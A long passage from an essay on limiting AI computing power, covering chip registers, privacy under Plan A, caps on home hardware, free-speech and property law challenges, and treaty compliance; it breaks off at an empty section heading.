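In *The Coming War on General Computation*, the writer and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) argues that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones a government or company dislikes. Legislators can ban hands-free phones in cars, he says, because a car without one is still a car. But he thinks computers are like wheels, and nobody can make a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers.

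To block an unwanted program, a manufacturer has to sell a complete computer with added software that watches for the program and stops it. That software has to be hard to remove, because the owner would otherwise remove it. Doctorow calls the result "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box". His best example is Sony, which sold 6 million music CDs that secretly installed software on customers' computers. The software shut down programs that tried to read the sound files and hid itself from the owner.

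Doctorow also learned from copyright law how such rules grow. Once publishers had locked their files, they wanted laws against extracting the keys, telling other people how to do it, and hosting the results. Copying still became easier. He expected industries with more serious worries than Hollywood's to ask for similar controls, and he admitted that some future programs would frighten him too. Singularity Weblog's *Copyright Was Just The Beginning* quotes him asking for ways to reduce the harm "without recourse to spyware".

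His argument applies to any rule that lets people keep a powerful machine but forbids one use of it. It is a weak objection to a rule about who may own ten thousand AI chips.

### Regulating factories instead of households

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made roughly this reply in July 2026 to critics of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China. He wrote some of the plan's text, so he is not neutral. He says chip factories, the companies that buy from them, and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train models would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs.

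Alexander compares this with the American rules for controlled substances such as the sedative Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies must register, keep the drug secure and accept inspections, yet a month's supply costs about $14 and few people would call the system dystopian. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance and raise chip prices by a few per cent.

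The comparison is more reassuring about cost than about privacy. Alexander mentions that pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult, so these rules collect personal data on many patients. Chip rules would avoid this mainly because households don't buy AI chips.

Togelius and Alexander therefore disagree mostly about how much hardware dangerous AI needs, and how long it will need that much. Governments can leave homes alone if it takes tens of thousands of chips, but if one good home computer is enough, Togelius is right that an effective limit would have to cover it. Alexander comes close to conceding this in an earlier Astral Codex Ten post. He writes that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, rivals can no longer make a deal that works without trust, and that completely stopping progress toward that point could require "authoritarian-seeming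 interventions". He wants the deal to achieve its purpose before then.

### A limit on large data centres only

If a limit covered only large data centres, the register would mostly list companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025. Inspectors would collect serial numbers, locations, electricity readings and samples of code. This information would include nothing about anyone's home computer, though a rival government could misuse it to steal trade secrets or plan sabotage.

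Developers can also rent chips, so cloud companies would have to know their customers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) cites a 2023 proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for identity checks like those banks do. A cloud company would record who a large customer was, who owned it, and how much computation it used, but would not have to read the customer's data.

A customer could avoid notice by splitting a job among several cloud companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the example of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. A developer could in theory disguise that training as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP, each occupying about 290 H100s for a day at the speed used earlier. Officials could recognise the pattern only by combining many companies' records in a central database. That database would show which firms, universities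 and campaign groups were renting a lot of computing power, and a government could use it to single out its opponents. But people who rent a few chips for a weekend could stay out of it if the threshold were anywhere near 290 chips for a day.

Some identity checks already exist. Alexander points out that in January 2026 the Trump administration required chipmakers to identify their customers and to show that those customers identified their own customers, with hardly any public protest. But the rules were part of a policy of selling certain chips to China, so the lack of protest is weak evidence of what Americans would accept for themselves.

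The greater risk to privacy comes from what people send to the data centres. Nobody would inspect the tenant's laptop, but the chatbot that writes her letter about the boiler would run on monitored chips. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that Plan A's monitoring equipment would make it technically easy for governments to read nearly everything people ask an AI to do. If businesses and politicians plan with AI, those requests would cover almost all of public life.

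Plan A would protect privacy through zero data retention, meaning that a company keeps no record of prompts and answers. *AI 2040 transparency plan* would allow this for ordinary uses such as chatbots, medicine and law, but only with models somewhat behind the frontier. Companies would have to log riskier work, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics. According to the critique, the plan would eventually allow full zero retention on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide, a weaker probabilistic version on 100 million, and none on 100 billion, so full protection would cover about a millionth of the total. The critique adds that governments could drop even this protection without affecting the rest of the deal.

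Defenders reply that chatbot conversations are hardly private now. Alexander describes a user who killed eight people in Canada months after OpenAI banned their account over violent posts. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to warn the authorities, and the company decided not to. American officials can also compel companies to hand over recorded conversations. But a company can contest the order, and it can't hand over what it never stored. Equipment that gave officials direct access would remove both protections, so Plan A could make privacy considerably worse if its promises were not kept.

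### The ban on new open-weight models

People who want private conversations can run an open-weight model on their own computers. Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but nobody would search people's computers for models they already had.

Alexander calls this a real loss of freedom but suspects it may be small. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 cost more than $100 million to train, and he doubts that companies would give away models that cost $10 billion. Few people run such models at home. The critics answer that smaller companies also run them on their own servers and sell privacy as a service. They compare this with encryption, which protects even people who rarely use it, because they can switch to it when they need to and its use is too common to look suspicious.

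One of Plan A's authors replied in the same discussion that the plan would still work without the ban and with much more zero retention. Another participant expected terrorists to use open-weight models to engineer pandemics. If Plan A's author is right, the ban is a separate policy against misuse, and a government could adopt the chip controls without it.

### A limit of eight chips

Yudkowsky and Soares's limit of about eight unmonitored H100s per person would apply well beyond large data centres. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, they accept that it would hamper a few people's interesting projects, but like the MIRI drafters, they would rather set a limit too low than too high. Nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so the limit would mainly affect university laboratories, small companies and a few wealthy enthusiasts.

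Eight H100s would take about ten years to reach the MIRI cap. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that inspectors must also monitor small clusters if owners can pool many of them.

Owners of more than eight chips would have to register them and accept some form of monitoring. Smaller buyers would probably appear in the records too, because otherwise someone could buy eight chips from each of ten dealers. Sellers would have to check identities and report serial numbers, and owners would have to report private resales, much as they do with cars. Officials could use inspections to harass a laboratory they disliked, and thieves could use a leaked register to find equipment worth a quarter of a million dollars.

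The intrusion would also depend on how many violations a government could tolerate. It could enforce the limit loosely with sales records, tips and ordinary search warrants. Finding every hidden cluster would be much harder. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, about as much as a home car charger, so a high electricity bill would be weak evidence of a violation.

Gaming cards make it harder to define an AI chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than AI chips and are arguably better value, though Alexander describes AI chips as very different from consumer hardware. By speed, about 40 RTX 5090s would equal eight H100s. If the rule also counted memory, as Scher and colleagues do for clusters, 20 would reach the limit. A household with one or two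 would still be far below it.

According to the same paper, governments could probably exempt consumer cards altogether. Anyone who bought enough of them to matter would stand out, and recalling those already sold would be impractical. The exemption would leave people with small amounts of computing power for AI, which is tolerable as long as small amounts aren't dangerous.

An enthusiast who builds home computers from old server parts objected in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that a fixed limit would eventually reach people like him. In ten years, today's data-centre chips may be cheap second-hand, and more people could afford nine of them. By then better training methods would also have given regulators a reason to lower the limit.

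### A limit that includes home machines

*How to Catch a GPU* leaves consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of its comparison of enforcement methods. Plan A has a fallback in case such devices become common enough for someone to secretly gather a dangerous number of them. If production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments could ration consumer chips or have manufacturers redesign them.

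Rationing would work through cap and trade. Governments would cap the total computing power that manufacturers could sell, and manufacturers would trade permits. Customers would pay more for a laptop but wouldn't need a licence, and officials would need only production figures.

Manufacturers could sell redesigned chips without limit, but many of Alexander's readers doubted that a useful one could exist, since graphics and AI rely on similar arithmetic. Designers could slow AI training by leaving out memory or fast connections between chips, and nobody would have to monitor the owner. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* notes that Nvidia has already limited the AI performance of some consumer cards. Such limits could also slow video editing, games or scientific computing.

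A chip could instead be designed to recognise AI training and interfere with it, which is what Doctorow warned about. In 2021, Nvidia made some gaming cards detect cryptocurrency mining and run it at about half speed. Within weeks, the company accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and by the following year miners could defeat it on most of the others. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions game consoles, which make it hard to run arbitrary software, as a model for limited consumer chips. Doctorow would see a console as a full computer that somebody else controls.

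Rationing and redesign might stop someone from gathering millions of devices, but they would be useless if a single existing computer could train a dangerous AI. Governments would then have to register home computers and make them report what they were running, or give up the limit. Officials, manufacturers and anyone who broke into the system could learn from the reports what people wrote, read and worked on. Doctorow cites a school district near Philadelphia that lent students laptops with hidden monitoring software, then photographed the students thousands of times, including at home and while asleep.

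The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks whether surveillance on that scale could ever be justified. He imagines that physicists have discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a source of electricity. Punishing offenders afterwards would not be enough, because a few people among billions would destroy a city whatever the penalty. Police would have to stop nearly every attempt in advance. Bostrom describes an extreme system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software watches for signs of bomb-making. He doesn't recommend building it now and acknowledges that it could help a tyrant. But he argues that some possible inventions would leave people to choose between something like it and devastation.

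That reasoning would extend to home computers only if a program trained on one could do comparable damage and nothing else could stop it. Larger AI systems in data centres might defend against such a program by finding and repairing software flaws before it exploited them, though they would help less against a new pathogen that spread before anyone had a vaccine. A strict cap would weaken this defence by keeping the larger systems from improving. The MIRI drafters hope to avoid Bostrom's choice by restricting research into better methods, which would mean monitoring researchers instead of households.

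### Who controls the permitted compute?

A limit could leave every home computer alone and still give too much power to whoever controls the chips that remain legal. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* warns that power may concentrate among model developers, chip suppliers and data centre owners. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute. Licensing could entrench such advantages, because officials would decide who could compete with the current leaders.

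The policy researcher Séb Krier accused Plan A of creating "state-administered scarcity rents", meaning extra profits that permit holders earn because the government limits supply. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* concedes that the plan gives governments a larger role in AI, but rejects the label of central planning because companies could trade permits under its cap-and-trade schemes. Governments would still set the total that companies divide among themselves by trading.

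Alexander's main defence is that power is likely to become concentrated if AI development isn't limited. If the race continues, he expects that one company will win it, and that either the company or its government will then dominate everyone else. Plan A would hold all developers to the same rising limit and make them publish nearly all their research, so that a company with similar hardware could catch up. The public could pay for computing time in the research data centres, run experiments on unfinished models and search the records for cheating. Smaller countries would receive a share of the chips. The team predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute.

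A government could adopt the controls and leave out these safeguards. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that this would always be in the interest of those carrying out the plan. Alexander partly shares the worry, and notes that a less idealistic government might ban open-weight models without making companies share their research. Some safeguards would be harder to withdraw than others. A government could secretly break a promise not to keep prompts, but taking back chips in another country would be noticed. Those chips would still offer limited independence, because Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China halt them remotely.

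*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* proposes that mid-sized economies jointly build their own AI. Plan A's rising ceiling would allow this, but the MIRI cap would stop them from training a model as strong as those the leading companies already have. The cap would also stop those companies from extending their lead through larger training runs, though they could still run far more copies of their existing models than anyone else.

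## Do rights to thought, speech and computing stand in the way?

A court could strike down a limit on AI even if enforcing it required no home inspections. Opponents of such limits have appealed to freedom of thought, freedom of speech and, lately, a "right to compute". Togelius wants lawmakers to recognise that freedom of speech includes freedom to compute, and to ban any attempt to regulate large models. Existing law doesn't go nearly that far. It strongly protects ideas and publications, but protects the training of very large models much less.

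### Freedom of thought

Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds most countries, repeats the right in its Article 18. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 22* (1993) explains that the right covers thought on all matters. Governments may restrict how people act on a religion or belief where public safety, health or other people's rights require it, but they may not restrict thought itself, even in a public emergency.

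Lawyers call this inner part of the right the *forum internum*. The usual reason for limiting a freedom is that its use can hurt others, and a thought that stays in a person's head hurts nobody. In *Freedom of thought*, a report he wrote as the UN's expert on freedom of religion or belief, Shaheed (2021) suggests that the right might protect people from having to reveal their thoughts, being punished for them, or having them altered by coercion or manipulation. States may also have a duty to create conditions in which people can think freely. He adds that the right's scope remains poorly understood, partly because courts usually decide such cases under other rights.

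Article 18 protects people, because the Declaration starts from the premise that "all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights" and the Covenant derives its rights from the dignity of the human person. Some machines may one day deserve moral consideration, but legislators would have to create rights for them. A compute cap does not violate Article 18 merely because the model it prevents could have thought.

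Research restrictions come closer to conflicting with freedom of thought. A government that copied the American "born classified" rule for nuclear secrets might be able to stop a researcher from publishing a forbidden training method, but it couldn't punish her for thinking of it. Compulsory lie-detector tests, a version of one of the checks Scher lists, would be hard to reconcile with the rule that nobody has to reveal their thoughts. The MIRI draft's secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries is compatible with Article 18 as long as nobody has to report an idea that exists only in their head.

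### When a machine is part of someone's thinking

Critics can reply that people think with machines, so limiting machines also limits people. The best-known argument for this is in *The Extended Mind*, a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as another person would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook should count as part of Otto's mind because it does the same job as biological memory. They don't claim this for every object a person uses. The notebook qualifies because Otto always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts its contents without checking.

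Shaheed reports growing support for applying this idea to the law, so that a diary, a search history or the contents of a phone could count as thought. He warns that this would cause complications, including in the justice system. If a phone were part of its owner's mind, absolute protection would presumably stop the police from searching it even with a warrant. The right to privacy, which allows exceptions, already gives phones and diaries some protection.

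The argument is strongest for a brain implant. Some implants already relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and others turn a paralysed person's brain signals into commands. On almost any view, a law that let officials switch off such a device, or made it report what its user was trying to say, would interfere with thought. The argument is nearly as strong for an AI assistant that reminds someone with dementia who her visitors are, since she would depend on it much as Otto depends on his notebook.

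Rules on neurotechnology have begun to address devices of this kind. In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on neurotechnology. It covers recordings of brain activity and other data that can reveal a mental state, such as eye movements and heart rate. It recommends that governments prohibit coercion, make any use at work strictly voluntary, and prevent anyone from using the technology to enforce political conformity. UN News (2025) describes the guidance as non-binding. The Recommendation is mainly meant to protect people from others who would use a device to read or change their minds. It also calls for fair access, which might help someone whose implant was under threat, but it does not establish a right to train large models.

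A training cluster meets none of Clark and Chalmers's conditions. Nobody carries it around or relies on it to remember anything, and the model inside it isn't finished. The caps are also far above what personal aids need. An implant's computer running at 10¹³ FLOP per second would take about 3,000 years to reach the MIRI cap, even if every operation counted towards it.

The tenant's chatbot is a harder case, because she may use it every day. But she probably doesn't trust it as automatically as Otto trusts his notebook. A cap on training would also let her keep using it and would only deny her a better one, and freedom of thought doesn't normally entitle people to better tools. The objection would become serious if improved methods led regulators to lower the limit far enough to cover phones and implants.

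### Is code speech?

American courts have considered code much more often than thought. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and in the 1990s programmers used it to challenge export controls on encryption.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to share the program or the paper describing it. Bernstein sued, as Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, and a federal appeals court ruled in his favour in 1999. The court reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The judges expressly declined to decide whether the same was true of object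 code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government settled before they did. The opinion therefore has no legal force, though other courts often cite it.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code deserved protection, but said judges should also consider what the code can do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did.

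"Code is speech" is therefore a poor summary of these cases. Rozenshtein quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that almost any object can communicate information about itself. Handing somebody a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, and robbing a bank would teach someone a lot about bank robbery. If communicating information were enough to make something speech, the First Amendment would cover nearly everything people do.

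It matters more whether the government is suppressing an idea or preventing something the code does. Judges demand a stronger justification the closer a rule comes to controlling ideas.

| Kind of rule | What the government usually has to show |
|---|---|
| Ordinary economic regulation | A rational connection to a legitimate aim |
| A rule that burdens speech regardless of its content (intermediate scrutiny) | An important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, and a burden not much wider than the aim requires |
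| A rule that depends on what someone says (strict scrutiny) | A compelling aim, and a rule narrowly tailored to it |
| An order or law that forbids publication in advance (prior restraint) | Very grave harm that is nearly certain to follow |

### A compute cap

A compute cap limits how much arithmetic a developer may do, regardless of what the model is meant to produce. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says that the First Amendment does not cover hardware and that software is a grey area.

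A developer could answer that a language model needs computation as a newspaper needs ink and paper. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that publications used. The first $100,000 worth each year was exempt, so only a few large newspapers paid. The Court objected that the tax singled out the press and, within it, the largest publications. Aguirre's cap would likewise affect only a handful of companies.

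But a general cap would apply equally to a weather-forecasting model, so it wouldn't single out speakers. Exemptions for particular uses, like those the MIRI draft allows, would weaken this defence because they would help a developer argue that the law singles out machines that talk.

The case for protection relies mostly on what language models produce. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and compares a developer's choice of training data and guardrails to an editor's decisions. He bases the comparison on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that social media companies exercise protected editorial judgement when they choose which posts to show. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024)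 also builds on *Moody*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the ruling in *Moody* but wondered whether it would still apply if a company left the choices to an AI.

Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, has been more cautious about chatbots. In May 2025 she let a mother proceed with a lawsuit against Character Technologies, whose chatbot the mother blamed for her son's suicide. Conway said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, though she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive it. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people use a model to create, without treating the model itself as a speaker. They point out that corporations have speech rights because they are associations of people, which a model is not.

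Even if the output is speech, that alone doesn't require the government to allow unlimited computation to produce it. Barthold's argument is strongest against a law that controls the content of models' output, which a compute cap would leave to developers. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and gave considerable weight to the government's judgement about national security. A court could treat a compute cap the same way.

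If training counts as protected expression, the written approval that developers would need in the MIRI draft's supervised band is a licence to speak. Mark and Scher explain that such a licensing scheme usually needs clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and that the government must justify any refusal. The draft would also let a Chinese inspector block an American training run. An American court would struggle to review that decision, and a treaty can't remove the difficulty. Supreme Court justices wrote in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that no agreement with a foreign country frees the US government from the Constitution.

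### A chip register

Owners of cars and aircraft already register them, and a register of AI chips would probably count as ordinary economic regulation. The most worrying precedent is the register of printing presses under England's Licensing Act of 1662, which limited the number of printers and presses so that the government could control what they published. Hostility to that system helped produce the modern rule against prior restraint. A chip register would look similar if officials used it to keep computing power from their political opponents, but a court could then block that use without abolishing the register.

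The questions on the registration form matter too. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech, because the requirement forced them to speak about controversial subjects. Serial numbers and addresses are much less controversial, so a register limited to them would be harder to challenge than one that also required owners to give their views on the dangers of AI.

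### A ban on publishing weights

Rozenshtein argues that nobody has a general right to distribute model weights. People use source code to explain ideas to each other, but weights mainly instruct a machine, and even a skilled engineer can't understand billions of numbers by reading them. Weights resemble object code in this way, which the Bernstein judges did not rule on. Rozenshtein would still protect the research papers and readable code behind a model. He would also protect someone who published weights as a protest against regulation, though the government could still win if its reasons were important and unrelated to the protest.

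The best reply starts from another exception Rozenshtein makes, that the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game, even though nobody reads its object code, because people may have a right to play it. A vinyl record is similar, since nobody reads the grooves. Rozenshtein thinks this exception seldom applies to weights, because most people use models through the cloud. But a cloud company can record what its customers write, and it can change or withdraw the model. Researchers who study how a model works internally also need the weights, and they publish altered versions to show each other their findings. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict both the publication and the use of open models.

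This reply is probably strong enough to give some users a First Amendment claim, but winning would be harder. The court in *Corley* held that the program was speech and still ruled against its distributors. Weights also differ from a record, which plays the same music every time, because weights that can write a letter to a landlord may also help someone attack a computer network. A ban on releasing models that had shown such abilities in tests would have a good chance in court. A ban on all new open-weight models, such as the one in Plan A, would be harder to justify because it would cover many harmless ones.

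The tests could raise a free speech problem themselves, because an examiner has to look at what a model writes to find out whether it gives instructions for a biological weapon. Mark and Scher warn that a court might therefore apply strict scrutiny, though they think the government could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid even peaceful legal training for designated terrorist groups, without proof that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher expect judges to accept a similar argument about biological weapons more readily than one about machines escaping human control. A test for political opinions would be very different. They give the example of DeepSeek's R1, which declined to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests; an American rule requiring such refusals would clearly be censorship.

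During the 2026 dispute over Claude Fable, Dean Ball, who writes *Hyperdimensional*, called First Amendment questions the most important legal questions in AI. thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, quotes him as urging lawyers to find better arguments than "code is speech". But Ball thought the *language* in "large language model" should matter a lot.

### A ban on publishing research

Research papers are plainly speech, so this measure faces the greatest legal difficulty. Mark and Scher conclude that an order against publishing AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he couldn't say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and lawyers often treat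 his words as the test for prior restraints.

The government would struggle to meet that test for an AI paper. The judge who blocked *The Progressive*'s article in 1979 was dealing with a weapon whose effects everyone knew. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. Government lawyers could now cite the attack on Hugging Face, but it did far less damage than a nuclear explosion would. They would also have to show that the particular paper would cause the harm. A method that cuts the cost of training to a third becomes dangerous only if somebody adopts it, obtains the chips and builds a harmful system, so the damage would be neither direct nor immediate.

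The MIRI draft's ban on teaching would face at least strict scrutiny, because whether a lecture broke the law would depend entirely on what the lecturer said. *Holder* supports the government's case only a little, because the law upheld there covered help given to named foreign groups and left people free to speak independently. A law against secretly advising a covert project might survive because it too would restrict help to a particular group and leave independent speech alone.

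Banning the experiments would be easier than banning the paper, because an experiment is mainly conduct rather than speech. Governments already restrict work with dangerous pathogens and can refuse to fund research they consider unsafe. Under such a ban, a researcher could publish an untested idea but couldn't legally test it on a large model. This would slow progress less than complete secrecy, especially for ideas that can be tested on only eight chips, but a court would have much less to strike down.

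### Vague crimes

A criminal law must also be clear about what it forbids. American courts can strike down a law so vague that ordinary people can't understand it or that police and prosecutors can decide for themselves whom to charge. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court threw out part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because it made judges imagine a typical version of each crime and then guess whether it was risky enough.

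The ban on superintelligence in the Sanders-Casar bill would invite a similar challenge, since a developer could face 20 years in prison over a disputed comparison with human beings. The MIRI draft's research ban has the same weakness, because a researcher may not know how much computation a method saves until she has tried it. An emergency change to the list of forbidden research would take effect immediately, so someone could commit a crime before learning of it.

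Legislators could reduce the risk by punishing only people who knew their work was forbidden and by letting researchers ask for a ruling in advance. An agency's list of specific banned methods would be clearer still, though violators might use a public list to choose which methods to try.

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is much less vague. Togelius calls limits on a model's size "hopelessly vague and circumventable", but only the second complaint is convincing. Developers may dispute what counts toward the total and find ways around the cap, but being easy to evade doesn't make a law vague.

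### Montana's right to compute

Montana law protects a right to compute as well as speech. The governor signed the act creating that right on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which argues for such laws, calls Montana the first jurisdiction in the world to enact one.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers government restrictions on owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes. The term includes hardware, software, algorithms and analogue devices. A restriction that infringes the rights to property and free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Under the act, an interest is compelling only if less restrictive means can't achieve it. This is essentially strict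 scrutiny, and it extends to hardware rules that would face much weaker review under the First Amendment.

The act lists some interests that qualify, including preventing fraud, protecting people from someone who knowingly spreads harmful deepfakes, and dealing with nuisances from data centres, such as noise. The list isn't complete, so a court could add the prevention of a catastrophe. An earlier text from the Montana Legislature accepted only interests in public health or safety, but the final version dropped those words. Lawmakers also removed a requirement that operators be able to shut down AI systems controlling critical infrastructure, and instead required them to have a risk management policy.

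The protection for "lawful purposes" is a little circular, because Montana could forbid training above a certain amount and then claim that such training was unlawful and therefore unprotected. A court would probably reject that reading, since it would make the act almost meaningless. A later legislature could also repeal the act.

The more important limit is that the act binds only state and local government and, by its own terms, does not override federal law. It could therefore help someone challenge a compute cap that Montana adopted, but not a federal one. If Congress limited AI training under a treaty with China, the limit would still apply to data centres in Montana.

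### Chips people have already bought

Owners could also claim that a limit deprives them of property. The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. The clause makes some limits expensive but doesn't forbid them.

The government would often owe owners no compensation for restricting how they use their chips. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers that people already owned, even though selling was the most profitable use of them. The owners still had the feathers, just as an AI company barred from training large models would still have its chips and could use them for inference. The company's claim for compensation would be stronger if inspectors made it switch its chips off indefinitely.

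The hardwired pause would go further, because owners would have to surrender working chips. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes personal property, in that case part of a farmer's raisin crop. Since the United States controls most of the world's AI compute, its government could owe much of the roughly $600 billion that replacing the world's chips might cost. The bill could be much smaller, because older chips lose value quickly and the government might offer inference-only chips as part of the payment. The government could also argue that it owed nothing for chips used in forbidden training because they were a public danger, but that argument would be difficult to make about chips used only to answer customers' questions.

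Inspections should cost the government less. The Court ruled in 2021 that California couldn't let union organisers onto farms without paying the owners, but said that ordinary health and safety inspections generally wouldn't require payment.

### How European law differs

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, judges generally ask whether a restriction on speech has a clear legal basis, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim, rather than applying the American levels of scrutiny. The Convention also protects freedom of thought, but Shaheed observes that the European Court of Human Rights has tended to avoid deciding cases on that ground.

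The European court is more willing to accept a prior restraint. In the *Spycatcher* case of 1991, it accepted British orders that stopped newspapers from printing a former intelligence officer's memoirs, but only for the period before the book came out in the United States, because after that the secrets were public. A temporary order against publishing a dangerous training method might therefore survive in Europe where an American court would reject it, but only until somebody posted the method online.

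The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and protects property and the freedom to run a business, but it allows proportionate limits on these rights. A compute cap would probably be easier to defend under these rules than a general ban on research. Governments that confiscated chips would still normally have to compensate the owners, so a hardwired pause would be expensive in both the EU and the United States.

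## Would governments agree to limits and keep to them?

A limit on AI could be legal in every country and still fail, because governments might refuse to agree to it, or might agree and then cheat. Vinge argued in 1993 that if one country held back, another would develop advanced AI first. A treaty could solve this by restraining all countries at once, but each government will comply only if it expects cheating to do it more harm than good.

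### When cheating pays

Suppose a government has signed a cap on training and is considering a secret project that would exceed it. If nobody finds out, the government gains G compared with obeying. If somebody finds out in time, it loses L, perhaps through sanctions or because its rival abandons the cap too. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth on average

(1 − p)G − pL.

Obeying is the better choice when this is less than zero, which means

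p > G / (G + L).

If a government would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, the chance of detection has to exceed 50% to deter it, or 90% if the gain is nine times the loss.

A treaty would be easier to keep if governments believed that superintelligence would endanger whoever built it. Nobody can measure G or L for superintelligence, but the formula can illustrate the effect. Let L be 1 and G be 9, and suppose a government sees a 20% chance that its secret project would end in a disaster it counts as a loss of 30. The gain from undetected cheating falls to 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 30 = 1.2, and the required chance of detection falls from 90% to about 55%. If the government puts the chance of disaster at 25%, the gain is negative and it would obey without any inspections. This helps to explain why people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone find a treaty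 more plausible than people who see it as a powerful weapon do. But the effect depends on what national leaders believe, and they may trust their own scientists to keep control.

Faster detection also helps, because inspectors have to find a project before it finishes. To have a 90% chance of catching a 12-month project, they need about a 17.5% chance of finding it each month. If better methods cut the project to three months, they need about 54% a month.

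A treaty could also make cheating less rewarding. Plan A is meant to do this by keeping legal projects far ahead of any secret one. If the gain from undetected cheating were only a quarter of the loss from being caught, a 20% chance of detection would be enough to deter it.

The formula is too optimistic in two ways. It assumes that other governments always punish a violation they detect. If they punished only nine in ten, even certain detection would barely deter a government that stood to gain nine times as much as it could lose. The formula also ignores the rival's behavior. A government that suspects its rival of cheating may fear falling behind more than being caught, so mutual suspicion could end a treaty that both sides would otherwise have kept.

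### Three inspections or seven

Governments have argued before about how much detection is enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Scientists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. According to War on the Rocks, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three visits a year, while the United States was asking for seven.

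Suppose instruments recorded 50 suspicious tremors a year and ten of them were secret tests. If inspectors picked tremors at random, three visits would have about a 50% chance of including at least one test site, and seven would have about an 81% chance. These figures are invented, and real inspectors would choose more cleverly. By the formula, three visits would be enough if a government gained half as much from secret testing as it would lose by getting caught. If the gain were twice the loss, three visits would be too few, but seven would be enough. Each government's number of visits was a political judgement, because a seismologist can calculate the chance of detection but not how much secret tests are worth to Moscow or how much doubt Washington should accept.

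The talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside, but it did not ban underground tests. Negotiators on AI could make a similar choice by limiting large data centres and leaving small clusters and research alone. But both superpowers went on testing underground for more than 25 years, so the exception allowed much of what they wanted to do.

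### What monitoring gives away

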